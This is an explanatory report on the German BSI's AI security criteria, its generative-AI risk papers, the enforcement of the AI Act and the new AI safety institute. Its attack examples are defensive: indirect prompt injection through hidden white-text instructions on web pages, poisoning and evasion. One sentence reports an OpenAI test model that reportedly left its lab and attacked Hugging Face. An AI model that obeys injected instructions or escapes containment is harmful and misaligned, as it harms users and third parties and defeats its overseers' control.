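# Germany's BSI and its AI security guidance, 2021 to 2025

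## What the BSI is and what authority it has over AI

The Federal Office for Information Security (Bundesamt für Sicherheit in der Informationstechnik, BSI) is Germany's national cybersecurity authority. It is based in Bonn and is part of the portfolio of the Federal Ministry of the Interior. Between 2021 and 2025 it published audit criteria for AI cloud services, three versions of a paper on the risks of generative AI, and joint papers with ANSSI, the French cybersecurity agency. These documents were voluntary guidance. But Germany had no market supervisor for AI until July 2026 and no AI security institute until August 2026, so the BSI was the main source of official German views on whether an AI system was secure.

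The BSI works under its own statute, the BSI Act (BSIG), which the Bundestag, Germany's parliament, revised in 2025 to carry out the EU's NIS 2 directive on cybersecurity. In its comments on the draft, the BSI asked for one set of IT security requirements across the whole federal administration, with no separate treatment for the Chancellery and the ministries. It also wanted its head to become the federal government's chief information security officer. According to *Germany is reinforcing its digital defences* (Zinn, 2026), the BSI's ordinary work is to issue warnings, minimum standards and recommendations, while the police prosecute attackers and the intelligence services deal with foreign spies.

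The BSI has enforcement powers in information security, according to *Germany Establishes an AI Safety and Security Institute* (Pralle, Frei and colleagues, 2026). These powers can apply to an AI system, but only because it is IT.

### Five jobs in assurance

Assurance means giving people who cannot inspect a system themselves checked evidence about its properties. Take a hospital that rents a cloud service to sort X-rays by urgency. It cannot look at the training data or walk through the provider's data centre, so it has to rely on someone else's checking. That checking involves five jobs, and in the years from 2021 to 2025 the BSI did only some of them for AI:

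- Writing criteria: deciding what a provider has to show, for example that it has tried its model out on manipulated images. The BSI did this in AIC4, its AI catalogue, which extends C5, its general catalogue for cloud services.
- Testing: examining the actual service against the criteria. Independent auditors did this for AIC4, and the BSI neither ran nor reviewed their audits. It did work on how to test. The BSI's *Artificial Intelligence* page lists basic research, test criteria and testing methods among its tasks.
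- Certifying: putting an official name to the result. An AIC4 audit ends in an auditor's report for customers, which is not a BSI certificate.
- Supervising a market: watching the products on sale and following up complaints. The BSI did not have this job for AI.
- Enforcing: ordering a provider to fix or withdraw a product, or fining it. The BSI had no such power specific to AI.

The BSI wrote criteria and researched test methods. Others did the remaining work, or no one did. A provider that ignored the criteria risked little beyond losing a customer who wanted to see a report.

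### What the BSI told the Bundestag in 2023

The Bundestag's digital committee held a hearing on generative AI on 24 May 2023, while the EU was still negotiating its AI Act, and sent out 18 questions beforehand. The BSI (2023) answered 13 of them in writing. It left blank the five on protecting minors, public money for computing infrastructure, dependence on foreign models, European language models, and the next stages of the technology, including AI agents.

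The BSI's main position was that regulation should depend on risk and application. A language model that drafts birthday cards would face different requirements from the same model in the control room of a power station, and whoever deploys it would have to prove that it meets them. The BSI wrote that suitable test criteria, methods and tools for this were still missing, and that it was working on them with partners in research and industry. This was two years after AIC4 came out. AIC4 covers cloud services and the AI Act covers far more, so the two are consistent, but the gap shows that the catalogue had settled only part of how to test AI.

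The supply chain makes it even harder to prove that an AI product in the cloud is secure, because the provider needs evidence from the companies behind the hardware, software, platform, development framework and data, and those companies may be in several jurisdictions. The BSI therefore wanted international standards to have the highest priority, with general security standards for every AI application and additional ones for particular sectors.

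The BSI also argued that, because the application determines the risk, the law needs no distinction between generative and other AI, and no separate thresholds. Developers of foundation models (large models that others adapt to many uses) would have duties only indirectly, when someone built a high-risk product on their work. The EU's final AI Act went further, putting duties directly on providers of general-purpose models and adding extra ones where a model poses "systemic risk". The BSI's view has some merit, since the same model can be harmless in one application and dangerous in another. But it works badly for a model that is good at breaking into computers, because that ability is a risk before anyone has chosen an application.

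The committee also asked about the open letter from the Future of Life Institute, a US non-profit, which called for a pause of at least six months on training systems more powerful than GPT-4. The BSI backed the letter's call for verifiable safety and faster work on governance. It rejected the pause, arguing that nobody could effectively check compliance. Instead, it wanted to keep such systems out of critical areas unless they had passed effective tests. Since test methods were still lacking, this implied that the systems would have to stay out until the tests existed, though the BSI did not say so.

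For models of a certain size and importance, the BSI thought it desirable that selected public bodies or researchers get confidential access to the model's parameters, the numbers that training produces. It wanted this access specifically to improve detection of machine-written text, which it said no existing tool could reliably detect.

### Three kinds of attack

The answers also name three AI-specific attacks, which run through all of the BSI's AI documents.

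In an evasion attack, someone changes a model's input so that the model misbehaves or its safeguards fail. A few stickers on a stop sign might make a car's camera software read it as a speed limit sign. With language models, the altered input can be ordinary text. For example, a web page might contain white text on a white background that tells any chatbot summarising the page to recommend a certain shop. This is an indirect prompt injection, an instruction hidden in third-party content. In its 2023 answers, the BSI groups it with "adversarial attacks", an older term for much the same thing as evasion.

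A poisoning attack happens earlier. The attacker tampers with the training data or the model's weights (its parameters) so that the model misbehaves later. For example, an attacker could add a few hundred adverts to a spam filter's training data, all labelled harmless and containing the same odd word. Spam containing that word may then get through.

In a privacy attack, someone queries a model to extract its training data or the model itself. An attacker might type the opening lines of a confidential contract and get the model to supply the rest. The name is a little misleading, because the data need not be personal. Collecting thousands of a model's answers to train a copy also counts.

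### Plattner's criticism in 2026

In October 2026, three years after the hearing, the BSI took a much sharper tone towards the leading AI providers when its president, Claudia Plattner, accused them of a lax attitude to cybersecurity. According to the Stuttgarter Zeitung's *BSI wirft KI-Anbietern laxen Umgang mit IT-Sicherheit vor* (2026), she considers the industry's voluntary commitments insufficient and wants technical regulation instead, with rules that settle who owns an AI, what its task is and what powers it has.

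These are roughly the questions an administrator asks about any account on a company network, and they make most sense for AI agents, which act on other systems on their own. The 2023 answers covered what a provider must prove for a given use, and Plattner's demand adds the question of who is responsible for a system once it is running. Recent events gave her a reason to ask. Hesse (2026) reports in *Bundesregierung*, citing the government's replies to two parliamentary questions, that the BSI had looked into a July 2026 incident in which an OpenAI test model reportedly left its lab environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

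Claude Mythos, a model from the US company Anthropic, is probably the best recent case for voluntary restraint. dpa's *Germany to set up national AI safety institute* (2026) reports that Anthropic warned the model could uncover vulnerabilities in operating systems and delayed its release. At first, the German government did not get access. According to Hesse, the BSI was in contact with Anthropic about the model by late October but had run no tests of its own. Even when a company acts responsibly, a national authority can still have to rely entirely on what the company tells it.

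### Who enforces the AI Act in Germany

The EU AI Act entered into force on 1 August 2024 and applies in phases. Each member state has to name authorities under the Act. A study by the Bertelsmann Stiftung (2024), a German foundation, considered the BSI as a candidate, along with the competition authority, the data protection commissioner, the Federal Network Agency (Bundesnetzagentur) and a new body. The government chose the Bundesnetzagentur.

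EU member states had to finish their laws implementing the AI Act by 2 August 2025, according to the German government's draft law as printed by the Bundestag. The cabinet adopted that draft only on 11 February 2026, according to Bitkom's *AI Act kommt nach Deutschland* (2026). The law, known as KI-MIG, took effect on 29 July 2026, almost a year late.

Under it, the Bundesnetzagentur is the market surveillance authority, the single point of contact and the central office for complaints (Bundesnetzagentur, 2026). It supervises AI in radio equipment and certain systems in sensitive areas such as the management of workers, critical infrastructure and education. In its own areas, it also enforces the Act's transparency duties and its bans on certain practices. Sectors that already have a supervisor keep it, such as BaFin for finance and the media authorities of the federal states for media. The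 European Commission's AI Office supervises general-purpose models.

The BSI's share is smaller and more technical. The BSI's *Stellungnahme des Bundesamtes für Sicherheit in der Informationstechnik zur öffentlichen Anhörung* (2026), its comment on the draft law in March, sets out four parts:

- It reports suspected weaknesses in the cybersecurity of high-risk AI systems, the category with the heaviest duties short of a ban, and cooperates with the market surveillance authorities on them.
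- Together with the Bundesnetzagentur it writes binding specifications for the technical testing of those security requirements.
- It becomes the notifying authority for high-risk AI in biometrics, which means that it authorises the bodies that assess whether such products conform to the Act.
- It helps to draft EU guidelines and standards, and the Bundesnetzagentur's coordination centre can call on it in difficult technical cases.

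The second item is the main change. The BSI had been writing AI criteria since 2021, but this is the first time it can co-write binding ones. Market surveillance authorities hold the power to enforce them. In biometrics, the BSI approves the testers who examine the product.

### The AI security institute

On 8 June 2026 the National Security Council, a cabinet-level body under the chancellor, decided to set up a German AI Safety and Security Institute. In Seoul more than two years earlier, Germany had endorsed an international statement supporting such institutes. The BSI "has so far carried out tasks in this area", according to dpa's *Germany to set up AI safety institute* (2026). It also took part in an international meeting on AI safety standards in Seoul in December 2025. According to a second dpa report, published later the same day as the first, the BSI had led the government's efforts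 on AI security, which in dpa's usage means protection against cyberattacks. The new institute has a separate aim of AI safety, which means keeping models from becoming dangerous to humanity. Neither report says the BSI led that work.

Germany's AI safety institute opened in Berlin on 31 August 2026, according to dpa-AFX's *Deutsches KI-Sicherheitsinstitut geht in Berlin an den Start* (2026). The digital and interior ministries set it up jointly. For now it is a virtual body made up of two existing authorities, with the BSI handling security and the Bundesnetzagentur handling safety. They examine leading models, mainly for their cyberattack capabilities and increasingly for the risk of losing control over them, according to invest-in.berlin's *Berlin Gets Germany's New AI Safety Institute* (2026). The institute is also meant to advise the government, share its findings with business and civil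 society, and work with its counterparts abroad, but it has no regulatory powers.

Pralle and colleagues see a problem in this arrangement. An institute of this kind depends on developers showing it unreleased models in confidence, and they may hesitate if its staff work for an enforcement authority. The Bundesnetzagentur could, for example, use what it learns to ask the European Commission to act against the developer. Pralle and colleagues propose that the institute share only general findings with the two authorities and keep developer-specific information to itself. I find it hard to see how that could work in the first phase, when the two authorities themselves make up the institute.

 

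The institute's funding and legal form are also undecided. Bitkom's *AI Security Institute* (2026), a position paper from the digital industry association, asks for at least 100 million euros for the first two years, on the model of the British institute, which has £66 million a year. Pralle and colleagues favour a limited company in federal ownership, because it could get exemptions from public-sector pay rules and carry money over between years. In late October 2026 the government had no concrete plans for the institute's long-term organisation, staffing or funding, according to the Bundestag's *Schrittweiser Ausbau des KI-Sicherheitsinstituts AISI* (2026). A figure of up to 250 million euros that appeared in the press that week is for a framework contract for AI platform services, not the institute's budget.

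The TÜV companies, Germany's technical inspection firms, also want a role in testing AI. In November 2026 their association and its partner TÜV AI.Lab called for independent tests of powerful AI during development, before release and in operation. According to *Frontier-KI* in manage it, independent testing organisations would contribute their knowledge of fields such as industrial plants, transport and energy. The association's members sell such tests, so they would gain from the proposed rule. But their complaint is similar to Plattner's, that much of what anyone in Germany knows about the safety of these models currently comes from the companies that make them.

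## AIC4, the 2021 audit criteria for AI cloud services

The BSI published AIC4, its catalogue for cloud services that use machine learning, on 2 February 2021. According to the BSI, it was an initial result of the Centre of Excellence for Artificial Intelligence, which the office had set up in 2019.

AIC4 is meant for customers who depend on a model they can't inspect. An insurer, for example, might rent a cloud service that sorts incoming emails into claims, cancellations, complaints and suspected fraud. The insurer can send it test emails, but can't see who is able to change the training data or whether the provider has ever tried to fool its own model. If a fraudster finds wording that keeps an email out of the fraud category, the insurer bears the loss.

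According to the BSI's FAQ page *Criteria Catalogue for AI Cloud Services*, the provider and customer must each do their own risk analysis, but customers usually lack the information to judge the provider's safeguards. An AIC4 audit is meant to give them that information.

### How AIC4 builds on C5

The BSI introduced C5, the Cloud Computing Compliance Criteria Catalogue, in 2016. It sets minimum security requirements for any cloud service, with or without AI. AIC4 extends the version published as *Kriterienkatalog Cloud Computing C5:2020* (2020). In the foreword to that version, the BSI's president at the time wrote that it was very important to the success of digitalisation that cloud services demonstrably have a generally accepted level of security.

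AIC4 adds criteria that matter only for machine learning and sometimes extends a C5 criterion, but it doesn't repeat C5. The BSI gives risk management as an example. C5 criterion OIS-06 requires the provider to manage risks systematically. The email service's provider might keep a list of risks, such as a fire in the data centre or a stolen administrator password, each with a person responsible and a countermeasure. AIC4 criterion SR-02 requires the provider to consider AI-specific attacks in the same process.

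For the email service, the new entries could describe three attacks. In an evasion attack, a fraudster pads a false claim with harmless sentences until the model files it as routine. In a poisoning attack, someone with access to the insurer's correction button marks fraudulent emails as harmless, and the provider trains the next version on those corrections. In a privacy attack, someone queries the model until it outputs parts of the customer emails it was trained on.

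Because of this structure, a customer usually needs two reports, a C5 report on ordinary IT security and an AIC4 report on the AI. According to the audit firm KPMG, an AIC4 audit is possible only if the provider already has a valid C5 attestation, the auditor's confirmation that it meets C5. But the BSI in principle allows the AIC4 criteria to be combined with other comparable cloud catalogues.

### The seven areas

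The criteria cover the whole life of a service, from development through testing and validation to operation. They fall into seven areas, shown here with examples from the email service:

- Security and robustness: SR-02 belongs here. The provider also has to analyse what would happen if the model were not robust, and put safeguards in place. It might find that a few spelling mistakes are enough to hide a fraudulent claim, and correct the spelling before the model reads the email.
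- Performance and functionality: the duty to analyse and improve robustness applies here too. A classifier that sorts the provider's clean test emails perfectly may do much worse on real ones, with typos and half-finished sentences.
- Reliability: the service has to keep working in operation, for example on the morning after a hailstorm, when ten times the usual number of claims arrives.
- Data quality: the training emails need to be good enough for the task. If clerks labelled half of the old fraud cases as ordinary claims, the model will learn to do the same.
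- Data management: criterion DM-02 requires the provider to control who has access to data. An intern in the provider's sales department should not be able to open the training emails, let alone edit them.
- Explainability: criteria EX-01 and EX-02 require the provider to analyse systematically whether customers need to understand the model's decisions and, if they do, to take suitable measures. The service could highlight the words that led it to suspect fraud.
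- Bias: a systematic error in the model's results. AIC4 covers it only where it affects information security. If the service misses fraud more often in emails written in Turkish, fraudsters can exploit that.

Under the explainability criteria, the provider decides how much explanation its service needs, and a provider that finds no need apparently doesn't have to build anything. The BSI tries to make up for this by requiring the audit report to document the need, the measures and their limits, so that the insurer can at least see when a provider considered explanations unnecessary and ask why.

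### How an audit works

AIC4 audits can follow the same procedure as C5 audits, which auditors carry out under ISAE 3000. BDO's *ISAE 3000* describes the standard as the overarching one for assurance engagements outside financial reporting and says auditors use it for subjects from data protection to supply chains. This explains why accountancy firms do much of the auditing.

First, the provider describes its service and its controls. A control is a concrete measure the provider says it takes, such as requiring two employees to approve every change to the training data.

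The auditor then checks the controls against the criteria. BDO's *BSI C5* describes two types of C5 report. Type 1 assesses the design of the controls, and Type 2 assesses whether they worked over a period of time. In a Type 1 audit of the email service, the auditor would check whether the two-person rule exists and makes sense. For Type 2, the auditor might take 40 of last year's changes to the training data and look for two approvals on each. If five have only one, the rule exists but staff don't always follow it. A customer with a choice should therefore prefer Type 2.

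C5 reports from two German providers show the difference between Type 1 and Type 2. centron's *BSI C5 Attestation Type 1* (2026) covers a managed cloud service. The auditor reviewed the provider's description of its internal controls under ISAE 3000 and issued an unrestricted attestation in a report dated 12 June 2026. Kisters's report (2024) is Type 2 and covers 1 July 2023 to 30 June 2024. Its auditor assessed whether the measures were suitable, in place and effective, and did so "with reasonable assurance", which in auditing means a high level of confidence short of certainty.

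Kisters's report also shows why such documents are worth reading closely. In the English version, the heading of the auditor's opinion refers to software as a service, but its first sentence refers to infrastructure as a service. This may be a slip, but a customer who rents the software would want to know which of the two the auditor examined.

Finally, the customer reads the report, decides whether the service is good enough for its own purpose, and bears whatever risk remains. Suppose the email provider reports that 5 out of 100 disguised fraud emails got past the model in its tests, and the insurer expects 200 such emails a year. About ten would get through. If a clerk reads every claim before paying, the insurer can probably accept that. If the model's output triggers an automatic payment, the insurer would make about ten fraudulent payouts a year, and it may want a person to check claims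 above a certain sum.

The BSI recommends that customers ask for both the C5 and the AIC4 report at the start and then regularly, for example once a year. Asking regularly is sensible for any cloud service, and more so for one that retrains its model, because the earlier tests were of a different model.

### The limits of the audit

The BSI takes no part in AIC4 audits, doesn't recommend auditors and doesn't receive the reports, so customers can't ask it whether to trust a report. It warns them that a report's value depends on how complete it is and on how qualified and independent the auditor is.

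AIC4 also has no certification procedure. KPMG offers to help cloud providers obtain "AIC4 certification", but the BSI writes that no such certification currently exists. The wording matters because people treat a certificate as a pass mark. A purchasing department that sees "certified" on a provider's website may not ask for the audit report, which contains the limits and the untested cases.

The most serious limit concerns robustness. The BSI wrote in the abstract of its *AI Cloud Service Compliance Criteria Catalogue (AIC4)* (2021) that the criteria set a baseline of security that independent auditors can reliably assess. On its question-and-answer page, however, it calls the extent to which robustness and explainability can be audited an open question. The two statements are consistent only if "reliably" refers to the provider's process. An auditor can establish that the email provider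 listed the attacks, ran tests and installed a filter, but it is much harder to establish whether the model will withstand future attacks by fraudsters.

The 5 in 100 from the example has the same weakness, because it covers only the attacks that the provider thought of. A real fraudster keeps trying, and once one wording works, he can use it for every claim he sends, so the insurer could miss all 200 emails instead of ten.

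The BSI answers these objections by saying that the catalogue creates transparency and leaves the judgement to the customer. It writes that the existence of a report doesn't by itself mean that a service's robustness or data quality is appropriate for a given use. There is a good argument for leaving this to the customer, because the auditor doesn't know whether the insurer will use the model to sort its post or to pay claims. An error rate that is fine for sorting post can be reckless for paying claims, so no general pass mark could cover both uses.

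The argument for transparency works best for customers who have their own security staff. A large insurer can read a long report, notice that the provider never tested emails in Turkish, and ask for a new test. A garage with six employees that uses the same service for its bookings will probably file the report unread, even though it bears the remaining risk just as the insurer does. Transparency also depends on the provider's testing, because an auditor cannot report the result of a test that nobody ran.

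Other limits follow from the BSI's mandate. The office says it has no mandate to make statements on ethical or moral issues, so AIC4 treats bias only as a security matter. If the email service ranks complaints from people with poor German last, that may be unfair, but AIC4 doesn't cover it unless it also creates a security problem. An audit covers the security of personal data, including attacks that extract it from the model. It doesn't establish whether the provider handles the data lawfully, so the insurer still needs its data protection officer.

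For wider issues, the BSI points to ALTAI, a list of questions from the EU's High-Level Expert Group on AI that also covers ethical, legal and ecological aspects. AIC4 is narrow enough for a formal audit, which is not possible with ALTAI. The BSI sees the two as complementary. An insurer working through ALTAI would be unable to answer questions about its provider's security, but could find some of the answers in an AIC4 report.

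The BSI also wrote the catalogue with the machine learning of its time in mind. It considered deep neural networks, as well as boosting algorithms and random forests, which combine many simple decision rules into one prediction. The intended uses were tasks such as classifying images or processing text and speech. The catalogue did not explicitly focus on federated learning, in which several parties train a model together without pooling their data, or on reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for its actions. The BSI says that parts of the criteria still apply to both but need adapting.

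The second omission has become more important because developers now routinely use reinforcement learning to train chatbots and agents. The catalogue suits a 2021-style email classifier well. But if the provider replaces the classifier with an agent that reads the email, looks up the policy and answers the customer, much of the risk comes from the agent's actions, which the criteria were not written to cover.

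### Few public reports and no second edition

Very few providers have publicly said they have an AIC4 report. One is Cognigy, whose platform automates customer service. Cognigy's *Explainable AI* advertises a white paper based on the platform's AIC4 audit, but it is marketing material and says little about how the platform did. Customers may see many more audits in confidence, but there is no official count because nobody has to report them to the BSI.

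C5 has been far more successful than AIC4. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, had 183 services in scope of its C5 Type 2 report for 2025 and says it has followed C5 since the BSI introduced it. The most likely reason is the law. C5 is a legal prerequisite for many service providers, according to heise online's *BSI criteria catalog for cloud computing C5 requires more*. A provider can therefore lose a whole market by skipping C5, whereas AIC4 matters only for winning customers who ask for it.

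AIC4 has had some influence on people who write standards, although few companies seem to have paid for an audit. The *Guideline for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (2023), an assessment catalogue from the German research organisation Fraunhofer, describes AIC4 as a well-known resource and presents itself as a complement to it. Meyer-Vitali (2025), in *AI Act / KI-VO und Standardisierung*, still lists AIC4 among the important sources for testing AI, alongside Fraunhofer's catalogue and a German roadmap for AI standards.

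The BSI never revised AIC4. It explains on its web page that it wants the catalogue to feed into international standardisation, and that it decided against an update because international work on test criteria and methods was still under way and changing quickly. This is reasonable if the standards arrive soon, but until then German customers have a catalogue from 2021. On the same page, the BSI still promises to take up federated and reinforcement learning "as part of the revision of the catalogue", which is hard to reconcile with its decision not to revise it.

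According to heise online, the BSI has replaced the 2020 version of C5 with C5:2026, so AIC4 now extends a superseded catalogue.

### The Cloud Security Alliance's comparison

Some evidence suggests that AIC4 has aged better than its date implies. The Cloud Security Alliance (CSA), an industry association, has its own catalogue for AI, the AI Controls Matrix, with 247 controls in its July 2026 version. The CSA went through them one by one and asked how far each existing framework already covers them. Bregkou (2026), in *AI Controls Matrix v1.1*, reports the results:

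| Framework | No gap | Partial gap | Full gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| BSI AIC4 | 210 (85%) | 34 (14%) | 3 (1%) |
| ISO/IEC 42001, a standard for managing AI | 145 (59%) | 97 (39%) | 5 (2%) |
| AIUC-1, a standard for AI agents | 70 (28%) | 73 (30%) | 104 (42%) |
| EU AI Act | 50 (20%) | 112 (45%) | 85 (34%) |
| NIST's AI risk framework and generative AI profile (US) | 18 (7%) | 119 (48%) | 110 (45%) |

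A full gap is a CSA control for which the CSA found no counterpart in the other framework. AIC4 has three, the fewest of any framework compared.

The 85% match is less impressive than it looks because much of the agreement probably comes from ordinary IT security. The CSA's matrix contains all of its general cloud controls, such as those for data centres and encryption keys, which AIC4 leaves to C5. A match this high is therefore possible only if the CSA counted C5 as part of AIC4, and Bregkou does describe the two catalogues as having a common foundation of "cloud security controls extended for AI". The AI Act and the US framework score low partly because they leave ordinary IT security to other rules.

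The comparison also measures only how much of the CSA's matrix AIC4 covers, so it would miss any requirement that only the BSI has. It counts every control equally, so a missing control against prompt injection would weigh as much as a missing paperwork requirement. Peer review of the mapping, which was open until March 2025 according to the CSA's *AICM mapping to BSI AI C4 Catalog*, should have caught some misreadings of the text. The mapping can save a provider from doing the same work twice, and Bregkou expects companies that already meet AIC4 or C5 to need few additional controls. But because it only compares two documents, it contains no evidence on whether any provider's model is harder to attack.

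### What the BSI wrote instead

The BSI went on writing test criteria after AIC4, mostly for particular subjects and sectors. Three catalogues came out by 2025.

QUAIDAL covers the quality of training data, one of the seven areas in AIC4. According to heise online's *Data quality*, it is mainly about documentation and data management. It also has a legal purpose that AIC4 lacked in 2021, because the AI Act now requires data quality in high-risk systems. If the insurer's provider worked through QUAIDAL, it would have a record of where its training emails came from and who labelled them, which it could show to an auditor or an authority.

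The second catalogue covers AI in finance and insurance. The consultancy iason reports that it came out of a BSI project called AICRIV Finance and has ten dimensions, including security and robustness. A company first answers a questionnaire about its system, which determines which parts of the evaluation apply. A model that sorts post is therefore not assessed against the same list as one that approves loans, whereas AIC4 left customers to account for such differences themselves. Companies can assess themselves or hire an outside auditor.

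According to usd's *New BSI Criteria Catalogues*, the finance catalogue turns the abstract requirements of the AI Act into a practical framework and combines process questions with technical tests. The AIC4 audit most needed technical tests, because they examine the model as well as the provider's paperwork. The consultancy d-fine writes in *Test Criteria Catalogue for AI Systems in Finance* that other sectors can also use the finance catalogue as a guide.

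The third is for generative AI in the federal administration. It covers a system from development to decommissioning and includes guidelines on risk analysis, documentation and regular review. It is meant for public bodies deciding whether and how to use a language model, whereas AIC4 was for companies selling a service.

In July 2026 the BSI returned to general criteria with a draft called A5, the AI Audit and Assurance Assessment Architecture, and invited comments until 31 August. According to usd's *A5* (2026), the first criteria form a baseline module for AI systems of any technology or use, and the audits follow the C5 approach under ISAE 3000. The draft addresses operators as well as providers.

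usd, a security consultancy, writes that the BSI is providing criteria and an audit method for trustworthy AI "for the first time". This is a little unfair to AIC4, which did both for cloud services five years earlier. A5 keeps the same kind of audit and drops the restriction to the cloud, so it looks like the successor that the BSI had decided not to write in the form of an update. An insurer that runs its email classifier on its own servers fell outside AIC4, and under A5 it could have the system audited as well.

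## The paper on generative AI and its three versions, 2023 to 2025

The BSI's paper "Generative AI Models: Opportunities and Risks for Industry and Authorities" is mainly for companies and public authorities that are considering using an AI service, whereas AIC4 was for companies that sell one. According to *Generative AI Models* (2025), the BSI's web page for the current version, the paper should raise basic security awareness and can serve as a foundation for a systematic risk analysis.

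Suppose a town hall wants a chatbot to draft replies to complaints about parking fines. Its IT officer can go through the BSI's list and assess whether each risk could occur there, how bad it would be and what would help. The confidentiality of inputs is very important because the complaints contain names and addresses. Nobody at the town hall will run generated code, so the risk of it damaging a server hardly matters. Someone at the town hall has to accept the residual risk, which is the risk that remains after the safeguards.

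The same list is of little use to an auditor, because an audit needs requirements that a provider either meets or fails, and the paper has none. For example, the BSI advises extensive testing but sets no number of tests or acceptable error rate. It also says that the list is not exhaustive, that some of it will be irrelevant to any given use, and that users will differ in how much risk they accept. For firmer requirements, it refers readers to C5, AIC4 and IT-Grundschutz, its general method for securing an organisation's IT.

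### What each version changed

Version 1.0 came out in May 2023 and covered only language models. The German original is dated 3 May, but later versions give its date as 15 May. In its written answers to the Bundestag that month, the BSI referred the digital committee to the paper for details.

The BSI's 2023 version, *Große KI-Sprachmodelle*, did not number the risks. It covered the use, misuse and development of models in turn, with countermeasures for each. It stated that nobody may process classified information through an external provider's interface without further safeguards, and suggested that companies could require staff to confirm payment orders over a separate, authenticated channel.

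In version 1.1 of *Generative AI Models*, dated 4 April 2024, Alt, Ibisch and colleagues (2024) numbered the risks, moved the countermeasures into a single list and added a table showing which countermeasure reduces which risk. They also replaced the term "adversarial attacks" with "evasion attacks", following the US standards institute NIST. The reorganisation made the paper much easier to work through, but it lost some useful advice. The new list omits the confirmation of payment orders. Its countermeasures are mostly for people who build, run or use a model, and an accountant who receives a forged email from the "managing director" may do none of these.

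Version 2.0 of *Generative AI Models* (Alt, Ibisch and colleagues, 2025) followed on 17 January 2025. It added coverage of image and video generators and renumbered nearly everything, with a conversion table for readers who had based a risk analysis on version 1.1.

| | Version 1.1 | Version 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Risks in proper use | R1 to R11 (11) | R1 to R9 (9) |
| Risks from misuse | R12 to R18 (7) | R10 to R16 (7) |
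| Risks from attacks | R19 to R28 (10) | R17 to R28 (12) |
| All risks | 28 | 28 |
| Countermeasures | M1 to M19 | M1 to M20 |

The total happened to stay at 28 because the BSI merged two risks in proper use into others and added two poisoning attacks. One of the new attacks, R18, concerns retrieval-augmented generation, in which a model looks up stored documents before it answers. The BSI recommends this technique against invented answers (M14), but an attacker who can alter the documents can then alter the answers. Version 2.0 states that countermeasures can create new risks and gives this case as its example.

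The one new countermeasure is logging and monitoring (M19). The BSI also added a sentence to its description of the risk of depending on a provider (R1), noting that users often get too little information to judge the risks properly. AIC4 was meant to solve this problem four years earlier.

### How the scheme works

The three groups of risks differ in who causes the harm. In proper use, nobody intends harm, but it can still occur, for example when a model invents a court ruling and a clerk believes it. In misuse, someone uses a working model for a bad purpose, such as writing phishing emails. Poisoning, privacy and evasion attacks target the model itself.

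Each countermeasure is marked with letters showing who can take it: D for developers, O for operators and U for users. The BSI uses "should" when it strongly recommends the measure or a comparable one, and "can" when the measure is optional but may be sensible. For instance, developers should check the credibility of every source of training data. They can collect web pages at varying times, so that a page an attacker has altered for a few hours is less likely to end up in the data.

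In version 2.0, only nine of the 20 countermeasures are marked U. The other eleven are up to developers and operators. If the town hall rents its chatbot, it can train its staff and limit the chatbot's access, but it can't clean the training data or filter inputs before they reach the model. It has to ask the provider about those measures. The BSI supplies a list of questions (M1), including one about residual risks, but nobody checks the answers unless there is an audit.

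Some risks have very few countermeasures. The table in version 2.0 marks only two for automation bias (R8), which is the tendency to trust a model's fluent output too much. These are explaining how the model arrived at its output and informing users about the risks.

### Indirect prompt injection

In one of the BSI's examples of indirect prompt injection, someone who collects email addresses for phishing hides an instruction in white text on a web page. When a visitor asks the chat tool in their browser to summarise the page, the tool passes the whole text to the model, including the hidden instruction. The summary then suggests that the visitor enter an email address on the page.

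This works because a model doesn't separate instructions from other text. It receives the visitor's request and the attacker's sentence in the same form and may follow both. Version 1.1 lists this weakness as R8, a risk in proper use, because it can cause trouble without an attacker; a harmless imperative sentence on a website may be enough. Deliberately exploiting the weakness is listed separately as R25, an attack.

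Version 2.0 lists indirect prompt injection as R28 and moves the underlying weakness into R3, on incorrect responses to inputs, in the same paragraph as spelling mistakes and foreign words. The weakness should be more prominent, because the BSI had issued a separate warning about indirect prompt injections in July 2023, calling them an "intrinsic vulnerability" of language models built into applications.

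Two countermeasures matter most here:

- Limited rights (M11 in version 1.1, M17 in 2.0): users and operators should give the application only the rights it needs. Operators can also make critical actions depend on the user's consent, for example with a confirmation button, and show the passage that triggered the action.
- Input checks (M13 in version 1.1, M12 in 2.0): operators and developers should filter out manipulative inputs where possible. They can look for invisible characters, and can put markers around the user's input to help the model tell it apart from instructions in other text.

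If the chat tool could also send emails, its operator should remove that right, since summarising web pages doesn't require it. If the tool does need it, users can be shown a button to approve or refuse each email, and a visitor who only wanted a summary will hopefully refuse to send off their chat history. It is a little surprising that the paper says only that operators "can" add this button.

However, limiting the tool's rights doesn't help in the BSI's own example, because the tool only writes a summary and the visitor types in the address. Only a filter that finds the white text, or a visitor who becomes suspicious, would prevent the damage.

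Alt and colleagues write in version 2.0 that there is currently no complete and reliable way to prevent such manipulation, although their table marks twelve of its 20 countermeasures as applying to it. Filters can look for white text, but an instruction can also be visible. In another of the BSI's examples, the instruction is in the middle of a 20-page datasheet for a game and reads like ordinary advertising. Markers help the model tell the texts apart but don't guarantee that it will. Confirmation depends on a person, who may stop checking carefully after approving many requests in a day. The only complete solution would be to keep other people's text away from the model, but then it couldn't summarise web pages. This illustrates the BSI's point that some residual risks can't be removed without limiting what a model can do.

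The paper's summary is more useful to a planner than the table. According to the BSI, the consequences can become very critical when a model processes text from insecure sources, has access to sensitive information and has a channel through which that information can leak. A town hall chatbot that reads letters from strangers, searches the residents' register and sends emails on its own meets all three conditions. If a clerk has to send the emails, an injected instruction can still corrupt a draft, but leaking data from the register becomes much harder.

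### The 2025 guidance on evasion attacks

In November 2025 the BSI published separate guidance, "Evasion Attacks on LLMs – Countermeasures in Practice". *Germany’s BSI issues guidelines to counter evasion attacks targeting LLMs* (Paganini, 2025) says the guidance is for developers and IT managers in companies and authorities that run a pre-trained model. This group is narrower than the general paper's audience, and it can change the system around a model even if it didn't train the model.

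The new guidance mainly adds an order of priority. The general paper marks twelve countermeasures against indirect prompt injection but does not rank them by priority. The new guidance comes with a checklist and a basic set of measures. According to *BSI*, a blog post from the cloud company ayedo, the basic measures are minimal privileges for the model's actions, labels and reasoning for data and actions, and structured prompts.

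Version 2.0 already included minimal rights, reasons shown to the user and markers around inputs, though the last two were optional. For an IT manager with a week to secure a chatbot, a short starting list is more useful than a table of 28 rows.

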